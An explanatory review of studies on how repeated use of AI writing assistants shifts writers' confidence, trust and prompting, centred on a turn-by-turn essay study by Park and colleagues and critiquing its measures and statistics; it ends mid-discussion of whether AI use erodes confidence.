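# Self-Efficacy, Trust and Prompting in Repeated Use of AI Writing Assistants

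## What the studies mean by confidence, trust and prompting

AI writing assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that produce or revise text in reply to a typed request, called a prompt. People use them for essays, reports, applications and letters, and tend to send several prompts in one sitting and return every few days for months. Researchers in human-computer interaction and educational psychology study how this repeated use affects writers' belief in their own ability to write and their belief that the assistant will do its part well. They also study the prompts, because asking for a finished essay leaves the writer with much less work than asking for criticism. The worry is that writers who doubt themselves and trust the assistant too much will accept text that they should have checked or could have written better.

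Most of these terms are older than chatbots, and an invented example helps to explain them. Dana, a second-year student, has to write 800 words on whether her city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Before she starts, she rates her confidence that she could write the essay alone at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and her trust in the chatbot at 4. She asks for a full draft, which arrives in seconds and reads better than she expected. She now rates her confidence at 4 and her trust at 6. She pastes the draft into her document, asks the chatbot to tighten the introduction and then the middle paragraphs, and accepts both new versions unchanged. She writes the conclusion herself and asks the chatbot what is weak about it. It replies that the conclusion ignores people who cannot reach the centre by bus. Dana agrees, adds two sentences of her own, and raises her confidence rating to 5.

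Each prompt with its reply is a turn, and the whole sitting is a session. Dana's sequence of confidence ratings (6, 4, 5) is a trajectory. This one is a recovery, because her rating fell by two points and then returned to within one point of where it started. Her pasting and accepting are reliance. Researchers also distinguish actual authorship, which is higher when less of the final text comes from the chatbot, from perceived authorship, which is how much Dana feels that she wrote the essay and was in control of it.

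### Self-efficacy and its neighbours

Psychologists call Dana's first rating self-efficacy, which in everyday language is confidence. Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, defined it as the "conviction that one can successfully execute the behavior required to produce the outcomes". He distinguished it from the belief that the behaviour would produce those outcomes. Dana may be certain that a well-argued essay earns a good mark but doubt that she can write one, and on Bandura's account the certainty will then do little to get her started. He was writing about treating phobias and wanted to predict whether people would attempt something that frightened them, how hard they would try and how long they would keep going. For a writer, the task is producing the text without AI.

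According to Bandura, people form this belief from four kinds of information. The most powerful is mastery experience, which means having done the thing before. Successes raise self-efficacy and repeated failures lower it, especially when the failures come early. Watching other people succeed also raises it, but by less. People with phobias gained more from watching someone struggle and succeed than from watching an expert do it with ease, and they gained more still if the person resembled them. A chatbot that writes an essay in seconds is very different from a classmate who struggles and succeeds. Persuasion is weak by itself, because praise that isn't backed by experience stops working after the next failure. The last source is bodily and emotional state, because people who feel tense before a task take the tension as a sign that they will do badly.

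Bandura argued that mastery experiences raise self-efficacy more when people credit their success to their own skill than when they credit an external aid. The more extensive the aid, the more likely they are to credit it. So a good mark for a pasted draft might do nothing for Dana's confidence in writing without help. But the treatments that worked best gave people strong support at the start, then withdrew it and let them succeed independently. Bandura's work can therefore support either the view that chatbots erode confidence or the view that they build it, and much depends on whether the writer eventually works without the aid.

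Self-esteem is a person's general sense of their own worth, while self-efficacy relates to particular tasks, so Dana can think well of herself while doubting her essay. Noba's psychology textbook chapter *Self-Efficacy* describes self-efficacy as a belief about what one can do with one's abilities, distinct from the abilities themselves.

The gap between people's confidence in their ability and their actual skill is easiest to see in AI literacy, the knowledge and competence needed to use AI, because researchers have objective tests of it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which the same people rated their own AI literacy and took a test. The correlation between ratings and test scores was .055 (95% confidence interval −.047 to .156), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The evidence is thin because all three studies come from one research programme, and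 the largest reports a p-value that does not match its own correlation. It also concerns knowledge of AI rather than writing. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a confidence rating as a measure of how well someone writes.

The related concept that causes the most confusion is AI self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can get good results by using AI. Dana could finish the term more confident than ever that she can get a good essay out of a chatbot, but less confident that she can write one without it. A study that measured only the first belief would report a gain in self-efficacy.

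The scales for AI self-efficacy make the confusion worse. Wang and Chuang, in *Artificial intelligence self-efficacy*, built a 22-item questionnaire that later researchers have reused. According to *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), they define the concept as people's belief in their ability to use and interact with AI. Yet the sample items in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, which used the scale, include an opinion of the tool (that AI products are helpful for learning) and a feeling about it (that the respondent is relaxed when interacting with them). An item about not being baffled by AI jargon comes closer to capability. A 15-item version for writing, in *Unravelling the relationship between self-efficacy and self-regulated strategies in GenAI-assisted writing*, is similar. Three items concern confidence in using the AI, and the other twelve concern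 how helpful it is, how human the interaction seems and how comfortable the writer feels. A high total could come largely from liking the chatbot. Yao and Fan (2026), in *Self-efficacy in AI-assisted L2 academic writing*, kept closer to capability in an 11-item scale developed with 680 Chinese students of English. It covers confidence in managing the writing process with AI, handling language with AI and using AI ethically, but not confidence in writing without AI.

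Even when a questionnaire item doesn't mention AI, it can be unclear whether students are rating their ability to write alone or with AI. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 13 Korean undergraduates write essays, most of them with some help from ChatGPT, and then rate statements such as "I was able to use evidence effectively to support my claims". A student could honestly agree with that statement even if ChatGPT supplied the evidence. Song and colleagues noticed this problem too, and suggest that full AI support may build self-efficacy for writing with AI but not for writing independently.

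Better wording removes most of the ambiguity. An item in *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students* specifies success "through my own efforts". In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) followed 302 writers through one session each and asked how confident they were of completing the task "on your own". Lee and colleagues went furthest. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers, described in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, they asked separately about confidence in doing the task without AI, in the AI, and in judging what the AI produced. Dana could easily give three different answers to those questions, such as 4, 6 and 3.

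### Trust and reliance

This research took its concept of trust from the study of people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a readiness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party" because one expects that party to do something that matters to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control it. People judge the other party on ability, benevolence and integrity, and some are more willing than others to trust before they know anything about the other party. Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party with a will of its own, so their definition has to be adapted somewhat for a chatbot. Park and colleagues keep little beyond ability. They define trust as the writer's belief at a given moment that the model will reliably support the task.

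Mayer and colleagues distinguished being willing to take a risk from taking it. In their model, a person weighs trust against the risk they see in the situation, and acts if the trust is greater. If things go well, the other party seems more able or better disposed, and trust is higher at the next encounter. With writing, it is hard to tell whether things went well. Dana can see at once that a paragraph is fluent, but she may never find out that a figure in it was wrong.

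In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on how people work with machines such as autopilots. They treat trust as an attitude, and class the definition by Mayer and colleagues as an intention. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and that intention leads to reliance, which is a behaviour, if circumstances allow. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, lack of time, the effort of using the system and people's confidence in themselves also affect it.

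Dana might rate her trust in the chatbot at 6 but use none of its sentences because her tutor forbids it. With ten minutes left before the deadline, she might rate her trust at 2 and paste everything. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer a writer's trust from the text they copy, or predict copying from a trust rating. Two separate questions require an independent check on the output: whether trust matches the chatbot's real reliability (calibration), and whether the writer accepts output they should have rejected (overreliance).

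### What a prompt asks for

Park and colleagues sorted 1,410 prompts by intention, meaning what the writer was asking for, and found five main kinds. The examples below are prompts Dana might type.

| Intention | What the writer asks for | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A whole text, a section or an outline | "Write an 800-word essay in favour of a congestion charge." |
| Editing | Changes to text that already exists | "Tighten this introduction." |
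| Ideating | Ideas, arguments or angles | "What would shopkeepers say against the charge?" |
| Information searching | Background, evidence or advice about writing in general | "Find a study of what London's charge did to traffic." |
| Reviewing | Feedback or a judgement on the writer's text | "What is the weakest point in this conclusion?" |

A prompt can have more than one intention. About 15% of prompts fit none of the five intentions, including questions about synonyms, pasted text with no request, and thanks. Two researchers independently coded two batches of prompts. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.87 on the first batch and 0.79 on the second, where 1 is perfect, so the categories are reasonably easy to tell apart.

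Dana hands over her text to improve it in both editing and reviewing, but the two differ in who decides on the changes. When she asks for a tighter introduction, the chatbot chooses which sentences are slack and what should replace them, then returns a complete new version. Dana can still refuse it, but she has to compare the two versions to see what changed. When she asks what is weak about the conclusion, the text stays as it was until she changes it, and she has to decide whether the criticism is fair, where to act on it and how to word the revision. Park and colleagues connect this difference to research on teaching, where direct correction tends to make learners passive while feedback that diagnoses a problem leaves the revision to them.

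The contrast is less clear in the data than in principle. The editing category includes requests for guidance on improving a text, which come close to reviewing. Chatbots often add a rewritten paragraph to their feedback without being asked, and a careful writer may go through an edit line by line and keep half of it. An intention code records only what the writer asked for, so finding out what they did with the reply requires separate evidence.

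### Turns, days and months

Researchers have looked for changes in confidence and trust on three time scales. The shortest studies collect a rating at every turn, so a participant's ratings may span less than half an hour. In the study by Park and colleagues, the median writing time was about 23 minutes. Other studies compare one task or session with the next, over hours or days. The longest studies repeat a survey over weeks or months, and each round is called a wave.

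Short-term changes in confidence cannot simply be extrapolated to longer use. Suppose Dana starts at 6 on a seven-point scale and loses a tenth of a point of confidence with each prompt. She would reach the bottom after 50 prompts, which a regular user might get through in a couple of weeks. Nobody expects that, for three reasons. First, a dip straight after reading a polished draft may be gone by the next morning. Second, the short-term and long-term processes differ, because comparing oneself with a fluent reply takes seconds, whereas gaining skill through practice, or losing it through lack of practice, takes months. Third, the short-term and long-term questions are often different, and a student's rating of "this essay, at this point" can fall while her general view of herself as a writer stays the same.

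A change measured over months doesn't show what happened from one prompt to the next either. If students' average trust rises between September and March, their trust might have grown a little with each prompt or jumped once when the company released a better model. The average might also have risen only because students who disliked the chatbot stopped answering the survey. Park and colleagues acknowledge the opposite limit in their own study, which is that a single session cannot show whether the shifts they recorded are temporary or grow into lasting change.

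### Changes within a person and differences between people

Repeated measurement also lets researchers separate differences between students from changes in the same student over time, which a single survey mixes together. For example, Dana and two invented classmates could each be measured in an ordinary week and in a week when each relied on the chatbot more than usual.

| Writer | Ordinary week: prompts | Ordinary week: confidence | Heavy week: prompts | Heavy week: confidence |
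|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Omar | 8 | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Petra | 14 | 6 | 18 | 5 |

The table's columns give the between-person comparison. In either week, students who send more prompts are more confident, by one point for every six prompts. The rows give the within-person comparison, which has the opposite sign. All three students are a point less confident in the week when they send four more prompts. Someone who calculated a single correlation from all six pairs of numbers would get about +0.59 and might conclude that chatbot use goes with confidence, even though every student is less confident in the week of heavier use.

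Both patterns are real, but they are relevant to different questions. Petra may be a fluent writer who enjoys trying out tools, which would explain the columns even if the chatbot had no effect on her. To isolate the rows, researchers subtract each person's own average from each of their ratings. Every student in the table then moves from half a point above their usual confidence to half a point below it. The subtraction also adjusts for differences in how people use rating scales, since one person's 5 may be another's 6. Park and colleagues give this as one reason for studying trajectories. The subtraction does not establish cause, because a hard assignment could have both led all three students to use the chatbot and lowered their confidence.

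A one-off survey can only compare people with one another. Han, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Assisted Academic Writing Experience and University Students' Academic Self-Efficacy*, surveyed 1,128 students in eastern China once, in March and April 2026. Students who reported a better experience of writing with AI also reported higher general academic self-efficacy, and the association was strong (a standardised coefficient of 0.67). The coefficient doesn't show whether any student's confidence had risen or fallen since they began using AI. In 1977, Bandura criticised researchers for measuring people's expectations only once, as though they didn't change, and he wanted both belief and performance assessed at the significant points of a process. For someone writing with a chatbot, the closest equivalent is a rating at every prompt.

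## How confidence and trust moved within one writing session

Park and colleagues had people rate their confidence and trust at every prompt while writing an essay with a chatbot. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only native English speakers who had used a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) in the past month. The results therefore don't show how a newcomer reacts to a first polished draft. The final sample was 302 of the 313 people who finished, after excluding ten who spent less than five minutes writing and one who took more than two hours.

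The task came from a US English exam that secondary-school students take for university credit. Participants had 30 minutes to write at least 300 words taking a position on a claim by the tennis player Naomi Osaka about embracing the present moment. They typed the essay in one half of the screen and prompted GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, in the other. Everyone earned £6.75, and the writers of the top 10% of essays earned another £6.75. This bonus depended on the essay's quality, regardless of how much the chatbot wrote, so pasting in a good draft from it was a sensible way to try for the bonus.

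Before the task, participants rated how confident they were that they could complete academic writing tasks in English on their own, and how much they trusted language models to support them in such tasks. Both scales ran from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). After each reply, once they had read it and perhaps used some of it, they rated how confident they were that they could complete this essay on their own and how much they trusted the model to support them in it. They had to answer before they could send another prompt or continue the essay, and the screen showed their previous rating beside each question. At the end, participants looked back over a timeline of their session, gave a short reason for each rating, and rated how far they felt like the author of the essay and in control of the writing.

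Participants sent an average of 4.67 prompts each, but some people sent only one and somebody sent 25.

### Who lost confidence and who kept it

People's ratings vary even when nothing has changed, so Park and colleagues used the minimal detectable change to decide which differences to count. This is the smallest difference between two ratings that measurement error alone would rarely produce. At the 95% level, it was 2.080 points for confidence and 2.037 for trust. The usual formula multiplies the typical error of a single rating by 1.96 and by the square root of 2, so the confidence threshold implies a typical error of about three quarters of a point.

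Participants could only give whole-number ratings, so the cutoff had to be 2 or 3 points. The researchers chose 2, slightly below the standard they started from, because a cutoff of 3 would have missed many real changes on a seven-point scale. They compared each person's last rating with the one from before the task, then checked the ratings in between for temporary rises and falls.

| Trajectory | What the ratings do | Example | Confidence | Trust |
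|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Never move 2 points from the start | 6, 5, 6 | 56.6% (171 people) | 76.5% (231) |
| Decrease | End at least 2 points lower | 6, 5, 4 | 27.5% (83) | 1.0% (3) |
| Recovery | Fall at least 2 points, then end within 1 point of the start | 6, 4, 5 | 10.9% (33) | 5.3% (16) |
| Increase | End at least 2 points higher | 4, 5, 6 | 4.0% (12) | 15.6% (47) |
| Reversion | Rise at least 2 points, then end within 1 point of the start | 4, 6, 5 | 1.0% (3) | 1.7% (5) |

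Over all turns, confidence fell by an average of 0.16 points per prompt and trust rose by 0.14. The decline in confidence came largely from the decrease group, roughly a quarter of the writers. They started at 6.00 and averaged 3.70 over the session, so their drops tended to exceed the two points the rule required. Confidence barely changed in the stable group, which started at 6.04, averaged 5.95 and included more than half of the participants.

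Park and colleagues found no significant difference in starting confidence between the stable, decrease and recovery groups, whose averages all lay between 6.00 and 6.12. Differences in starting confidence therefore don't appear to explain why the groups diverged, but the test was fairly weak. Most people started near the top of the scale, which left few unconfident writers to compare. The test also omitted the 12 people whose confidence rose, all of whom must have started at 5 or lower.

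Confidence fell more often than it rose, with 83 decreases and 12 increases, but the scale must have exaggerated this imbalance. A writer who starts at 6 or 7 can fall by two points but cannot rise by two, and with starting averages around 6, most participants were probably in that position. The ceiling is unlikely to explain the whole imbalance, because it also applied to trust, which increased in 47 cases and decreased in only 3.

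Park and colleagues conclude that trust rose mainly among people who began with less of it. The 47 people whose trust increased had started at an average of 4.00, compared with 5.96 for the stable group. The scale's ceiling weakens this conclusion, because nobody who began at 6 or 7 could be counted as having increased, which guarantees some of the difference. Some of the 47 may also have given an unusually low first rating by chance and then returned to their normal level.

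Another problem is that the starting rating concerned academic writing in general, while every later rating concerned this essay. Suppose Dana rates herself 6 for academic writing but has never heard of Naomi Osaka, and would have rated herself 4 for this essay on reading the topic. Even if the chatbot's first reply had no effect on her, her next rating would be 4, and she would appear to have lost two points of confidence. *Development and validation of a genre-based second language (L2) writing self-efficacy scale* (2023) treats confidence in skills such as grammar, in particular tasks such as a term paper, and in meeting a course's standards as separate things to measure, and cites Bandura's advice to fit the questions to the task. Asking participants about this essay after they had seen the topic but before the chatbot was available would have solved the problem.

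A single question also can't show which part of a writer's confidence fell. *The role of writing motives in the interplay between implicit theories* (2023) used a 16-statement scale for argumentative writing, with answers from 0 to 100 and separate scores for following conventions such as spelling, managing oneself while writing, and putting together an argument. A scale like that might show that Dana had lost confidence in her phrasing but not in her arguments, and it would leave her scores more room to change near the top. Answering 16 questions before every prompt would be impractical, so a reasonable compromise would be to use a long questionnaire at the start and end of the session and the single question in between.

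Some of the 33 recoveries are probably noise. The 95% standard applies to one comparison between two ratings, but a writer with five prompts has four intermediate ratings, any of which could be low by chance. A temporary dip is therefore more likely to appear in a longer session, and it can't appear in a session with only one prompt.

### How trust and confidence moved together

Park and colleagues related the two ratings using mixed-effects regressions, which allow each writer their own starting level and rate of change and estimate the average rate across writers. Confidence fell by 0.115 points per prompt (standard error 0.023) for a writer with average trust, and trust rose by 0.111 points per prompt (standard error 0.011) for a writer with average confidence. Each change adds up to about half a point over a session of average length.

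It is tempting to picture a seesaw, on which each writer's confidence sinks as their trust climbs. The regressions don't support that picture. An extra point of trust went with an extra 0.100 points of confidence, so the two tended to be high together. Confidence also fell more slowly when trust was high. The interaction between turn and trust was +0.038 (standard error 0.009), which means that each point of trust above the average reduced the fall by 0.038 points per prompt. Since average trust was about 6, the model's prediction is:

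change in confidence per prompt = −0.115 + 0.038 × (trust − 6)

| Trust rating | Predicted change per prompt | Predicted change over five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.077 | −0.39 |
| 6 | −0.115 | −0.58 |
| 5 | −0.153 | −0.77 |
| 4 | −0.191 | −0.96 |

Even a writer with complete trust is predicted to lose confidence, though at less than half the rate of a writer at the midpoint of the trust scale. The predicted loss would reach zero at a trust rating of about 9, but the scale stops at 7. Moving both estimates to the more favourable ends of their 95% confidence intervals lowers that rating to about 7.3, still above the scale's maximum. These predictions are for the average writer, and some individuals did gain confidence.

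The regression for trust shows a similar pattern. Confidence by itself did not predict trust, but trust rose faster among writers who felt more able to do without the chatbot (an interaction of +0.017). With average confidence at 5.07, the model predicts that trust rises by about 0.14 points per prompt for a writer with a confidence score of 7 and about 0.08 for a writer with a score of 3.

Park and colleagues suggest that high trust may protect a writer's confidence. This claim is about changes within a person, which their regression doesn't isolate because they measured trust relative to the average of the whole sample, not each writer's own average. A rating of 7 could therefore come from a writer who generally likes new tools, or from one who trusts the chatbot more than usual at that moment. According to *Testing for Within × Within and Between × Within Moderation* (2022), an interaction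 term that uses such a rating without separating the two sources mixes both effects, and the resulting bias is hard to predict.

*The Hitchhiker's guide to longitudinal models* (2023) warns that researchers can mistake a difference between people for a process within a person. If that has happened here, making Dana trust the chatbot more would not help her confidence. The researchers could check this with their existing data by entering each writer's average trust and their departures from that average as separate variables, then seeing which one predicts a slower fall in confidence.

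### The prompts that went with each trajectory

Park and colleagues calculated the share of each writer's prompts that had each intention, then compared these shares between trajectories. They included only trajectories that at least a tenth of participants followed: stable, decrease and recovery for confidence, and stable and increase for trust.

| Intention | Share of all prompts | Difference between confidence trajectories | Difference between trust trajectories |
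|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 26.1% | None significant | None significant |
| Editing | 21.6% | Higher in decrease than in stable | None significant |
| Information searching | 16.3% | None significant | Higher in increase than in stable |
| Ideating | 13.1% | None significant | None significant |
| Reviewing | 7.4% | Higher in recovery than in decrease | None significant |

Writers who lost confidence did not devote a significantly larger share of their prompts to drafting, which is surprising because asking for a whole essay seems to give up more of the work than asking for changes to one. They differed in what they did with the text afterwards. Among pairs of consecutive prompts, they had a higher share of drafting followed by editing, and of editing followed by more editing, than writers whose confidence was stable. Dana asked for a draft and then two edits, which makes one of each pair,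 so until her last prompt, a request for a review, she was behaving like a typical member of the decrease group.

Writers can still contribute their own ideas when they ask a chatbot to edit. In one of the real prompts that Park and colleagues reproduce, a participant asked the chatbot to "add a bit about my travels to Japan" and about the importance of mindfulness there. The participant supplied the idea and the experience, and left the chatbot to write the sentences. A request to polish the whole essay would also count as editing, although it contains no new material from the writer. If only the second kind of request goes with falling confidence, grouping both kinds together would understate the link.

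Session length may account for some of the editing result. A writer can't ask for edits until there is something to edit, so editing tends to come later in a session, when average confidence is lower. Someone who sends a single prompt has no consecutive pairs and little opportunity to lose confidence gradually. Using shares instead of counts prevents people who sent many prompts from dominating the result, but it doesn't account for the order of events. It would be better to compare writers at the same point in their sessions, for example after the third prompt, and test whether those who had just requested an edit rated themselves lower than those who had just requested something else.

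The evidence linking reviewing to recovery is weaker than the evidence linking editing to decline. The overall test for reviewing gave a statistic of 6.71 (p-value about 0.035). Park and colleagues ran the same test for five intentions. They corrected for comparing several pairs of groups within each intention, but a simple correction for the five tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.01. Editing, with a p-value of about 0.001, would still be significant, but reviewing would not. The recovery group also had only 33 people, and all 302 participants together sent only 105 reviewing prompts.

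A higher share of reviewing prompts over a whole session does not show whether the reviews came before or after the recovery. A writer might feel more capable after asking for feedback and finding the criticism manageable, or might first gain confidence by writing two good paragraphs and only then be willing to submit them for criticism. The recorded sessions contain the order of events, so the researchers could check whether ratings rose before or after reviews, though with 33 people the answer would be rough.

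In a supplementary analysis, Park and colleagues compared the ratings attached to individual prompts. Confidence was lower on editing turns than on ideating, searching or reviewing turns, and lower on drafting turns than on ideating or reviewing turns. They infer that writers ask for drafts and edits when they feel less capable. But participants gave each rating after the reply arrived, so a low rating on an editing turn could just as well be a reaction to the edit. Only an experiment that assigns people to different kinds of help could show whether editing requests lower confidence. The analysis also pools all prompts, so someone who sent 25 has 25 times the weight of someone who sent one. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the analysis as exploratory.

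Writers whose trust increased devoted more of their prompts to searching for information, such as background on Osaka or a study of mindfulness. Yet trust was lowest on searching turns, at an average of 5.76, and higher on editing and reviewing turns. These findings can both be true because the writers whose trust increased had started with such low trust. For example, if a writer begins with a trust rating of 4, then gives 5 after one search and 6 after another, her trust has risen by two points, but her searching turns average 5.5, which is below the overall mean of 6.

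Park and colleagues think that doubtful writers use searches to deal with their doubts and, once satisfied, let the model work on the text. This is plausible, since people often test a stranger's knowledge before handing over anything important. But the researchers did not report whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Someone who asks for a scientific study and receives a convincing description of one that doesn't exist may trust the chatbot more afterwards, and the rise in trust would look the same in the ratings as one that followed a correct answer.

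### How much of the essay was the writer's own

Park and colleagues measured actual authorship by comparing each finished essay with what the chatbot wrote during the session. Chatbots often rephrase a user's ideas, so the researchers first removed any chatbot text that only restated the participant's own messages. They then measured overlap in two ways. Lexical overlap is the proportion of three-word sequences in the chatbot's text that also occur in the essay, and it detects copying. Semantic similarity uses another AI model to convert each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures how closely the lists match, so it can also detect paraphrase.

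On both measures, writers whose confidence fell had taken more from the chatbot than writers whose confidence was stable. The recovery group did not differ significantly from either. The differences in perceived authorship were clearer. Writers with stable confidence felt most like the author of their essay, followed by those whose confidence recovered and then those whose confidence fell. The stable group also felt more in control of the writing than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

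Writers' confidence during the session was much more closely related to how they felt about the essay than to how much they had copied. Dividing each test statistic by one less than the number of people in the comparison gives a rough effect size. By that measure, a writer's confidence trajectory accounts for about 4% of the variation in lexical overlap, about 9% in feeling in control, and about 21% in feeling like the author. One likely reason for the difference is that the same person gave the confidence and authorship ratings within a few minutes. The questions are also close in meaning, since someone who has just decided that they couldn't have written the essay alone is unlikely to feel that they wrote it.

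The overlap measure is the share of the chatbot's text that ended up in the essay, not the share of the essay that came from the chatbot, so a low figure such as 4% doesn't necessarily mean that writers wrote most of their essays themselves. Suppose Dana asks for one 300-word draft and pastes it in unchanged. Her overlap is close to 100%. If Omar asks for three completely different 300-word drafts and pastes in one, his overlap is about 33%, although he wrote no more of his essay than Dana did. A writer who asks for ten counterarguments and uses one could also score low, but that score would correctly reflect how little of the essay came from the chatbot. Also reporting the share of each essay that came from the chatbot would distinguish this writer from Omar.

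Raw semantic similarity scores can't measure how much each writer borrowed from the chatbot. Everyone was writing about the same claim by the same tennis player, so even an essay written without help would resemble the chatbot's text to some degree. This overlap doesn't bias the comparison between groups in any obvious direction.

Writers with different trust trajectories did not differ significantly on any of the four authorship measures. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because writers whose trust rose did not copy noticeably more. It may also be that the groups ended the session with levels of trust too similar to reveal a difference. The writers whose trust increased began at an average of 4 and must have gained at least two points each, so they finished at an average of 6 or higher, about where the stable group had been throughout.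 Too few writers were distrustful at the end of the session to show how distrust affects copying.

Copying a lot isn't necessarily overreliance, because the copied text may have been good. A language model scored the essays and one of the researchers checked and adjusted the scores, but the researchers report the grades only as the basis for the bonus. Comparing grades between trajectories would show whether the writers who lost confidence and copied more at least ended up with better essays.

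### What else could have moved the ratings

Everyone in the study had the chatbot, so Park and colleagues can't say how much confidence people would have lost by writing the same essay without it. Half an hour is not long for an essay on an unfamiliar claim, and some people probably discover halfway through that the task is harder than it looked and would lose confidence with or without AI. The study lacked a comparison group that wrote without the chatbot and answered the same question every few minutes. Song and colleagues included a group without AI in their pilot, but it had only two people.

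Another option is to measure the same people more than once before an intervention. In *A scaffolding intervention to improve self-efficacy in source-based argumentative writing* (2024), researchers measured students' confidence twice in the two weeks before a course of structured writing help and found no significant change. After the course, confidence had risen on 14 of the 17 questionnaire statements. The lack of significant change beforehand makes it more believable that the course was responsible. It also suggests that confidence in argumentative writing doesn't change much without an intervention, although two ordinary weeks are a poor guide to what happens in a timed 30-minute session.

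For trust, a group using a chatbot that made more mistakes would be a better comparison than a group without AI, whose members would have no chatbot to rate. If trust rose by 0.11 points per prompt with both chatbots, the increase would have more to do with familiarity or fluent prose than with performance.

The ratings themselves may have changed what people did. When asked afterwards, 76.7% of participants said that the ratings had not affected how they used the chatbot, while 19.2% said that the ratings had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices. Those answers cover only the effects that people noticed. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, looked for effects that people might not notice. In their first experiment, 102 people solved visual reasoning puzzles and gave a rating after each one. Some rated how confident they were in their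 solution, others rated how confident they were that two coloured squares matched, and the rest rated to what extent the squares matched, without the word "confident".

Average scores were about the same in all three groups. But when the question contained the word "confident", even if it was about the squares, people who had expected to do well did better relative to people who had expected to do badly. A second experiment, with 121 people, again found that confidence ratings widened this difference, this time mainly because people with low expectations did worse. Replacing "confident" with "likely" seemed to remove the effect, although the two wordings did not differ significantly in a direct comparison. Double and Birney suggest that the word draws people's attention to what they already believe about themselves.

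Participants in the essay study read the word "confident" at the end of every turn. If reading it affects writers as it seems to affect people solving puzzles, it could have made unsure writers do worse, and perhaps ask the chatbot for help more often, while helping self-assured writers. That would widen the differences between trajectories without necessarily changing the average. The puzzle experiments measured performance but not confidence or requests for help, so this is a possible flaw in the essay study that hasn't been demonstrated.

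The wider evidence is mixed. In their review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019), Double and Birney list several studies in which confidence ratings made no difference, including one with general knowledge questions, and *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (2024) also cites findings on both sides. The review describes another result that would push the essay ratings in the opposite direction. People who gave confidence ratings during a reasoning task judged their performance less accurately afterwards, and their final judgements stayed closer to their initial predictions. Showing writers their previous rating, as Park and colleagues did, would probably also keep new ratings close to earlier ones, because many people like to be consistent. If so, confidence and trust may have changed more than the recorded ratings did.

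Researchers could test whether the repeated questions affected the results by asking half of the participants to rate themselves at every prompt and the other half only at the beginning and end. If both halves sent similar prompts and finished with similar ratings, that would suggest the interruptions were harmless. Park and colleagues propose replacing the questions with signs such as eye movements or pauses in typing, but researchers would first have to show that a long pause means doubt and not, say, a search for the right word.

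They also raise the possibility that people who found the ratings annoying did some of the work in another chatbot, where the study could not record it. The study would then have undercounted their prompts and copying, making the link between prompting, copying and confidence look weaker than it is.

The reasons for the changes are also unclear. Park and colleagues suspect that writers compare themselves unfavorably with the chatbot's fluent replies, but the ratings and prompts alone aren't enough to test this. The short explanations that participants wrote for each rating might help. The researchers used them to screen out careless answers but have not published an analysis of them. With more than a thousand explanations, they could count how many of the 83 people whose confidence fell mentioned the quality of the chatbot's writing, and how many mentioned time pressure, the topic or poor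 sleep.

The numbers also come from one model, one essay topic and one kind of participant. A student handing in work under her own name has more reason to care about authorship than someone working for a bonus, and a second-language writer might see the chatbot's fluency quite differently. Park and colleagues did not contact the participants again, so it isn't known how many of the 83 were as sure of themselves as ever the next time they wrote.

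## Whether AI use lowers confidence or low confidence leads to AI use

Researchers have two explanations of how confidence and AI use affect each other over months. In the erosion explanation, people who keep handing their writing to a chatbot stop believing they can do it themselves. In the compensation explanation, people who already doubt their writing turn to the chatbot because they expect to do badly without it. Researchers can't tell the two apart from a single survey, because heavy users would be less confident than light users in either case. Restricting AI makes sense if its use is lowering students' confidence, but if the doubt came first, a restriction takes away their way of coping without making them more confident.

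### Why relying on AI could lower confidence

The argument that AI use lowers confidence begins with Bandura's claim that people become confident mainly by succeeding at a task themselves. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) describes a student who has a chatbot write an email for her. If the email gets a warm, prompt reply, she learns that the chatbot writes good emails, but not whether she could have written one herself.

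Delegation also replaces practice. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using something outside one's head, such as a shopping list, to save mental effort. *Thinking with the Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and writing, distinguishes offloading storage from offloading generation, which is the work of forming ideas and composing sentences. Dana can do without practice at memorising groceries, but her course exists to teach her to compose an argument, and she doesn't practise that when a chatbot writes her draft.

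How much practice a student loses by using AI depends on what she would have done without it. If she would have written the essay herself, she loses a chance to succeed at it, but if she would have missed the deadline, she loses nothing. If she writes her own draft and asks the AI only for criticism, she keeps the experience of writing it, which may be why confidence has risen in some courses that include AI help.

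Lost practice explains why confidence might fail to grow, but it explains less well why confidence would fall. Someone who delegates her reports for six months still remembers writing dozens of them. Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, claim that confidence ends up lower than it would otherwise have been. On this account, a student's confidence could stay level all year and still count as eroded, if writing without AI would have raised it. This is plausible, but checking it requires a comparison group that writes without AI.

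An actual fall in confidence needs a further explanation, and the most common one is upward comparison, which means comparing oneself with someone who performs better. A chatbot writes a fluent version of Dana's paragraph in seconds while she is still struggling with her own. Park and colleagues suspected that this kind of comparison caused the turn-by-turn decline in their essay study.

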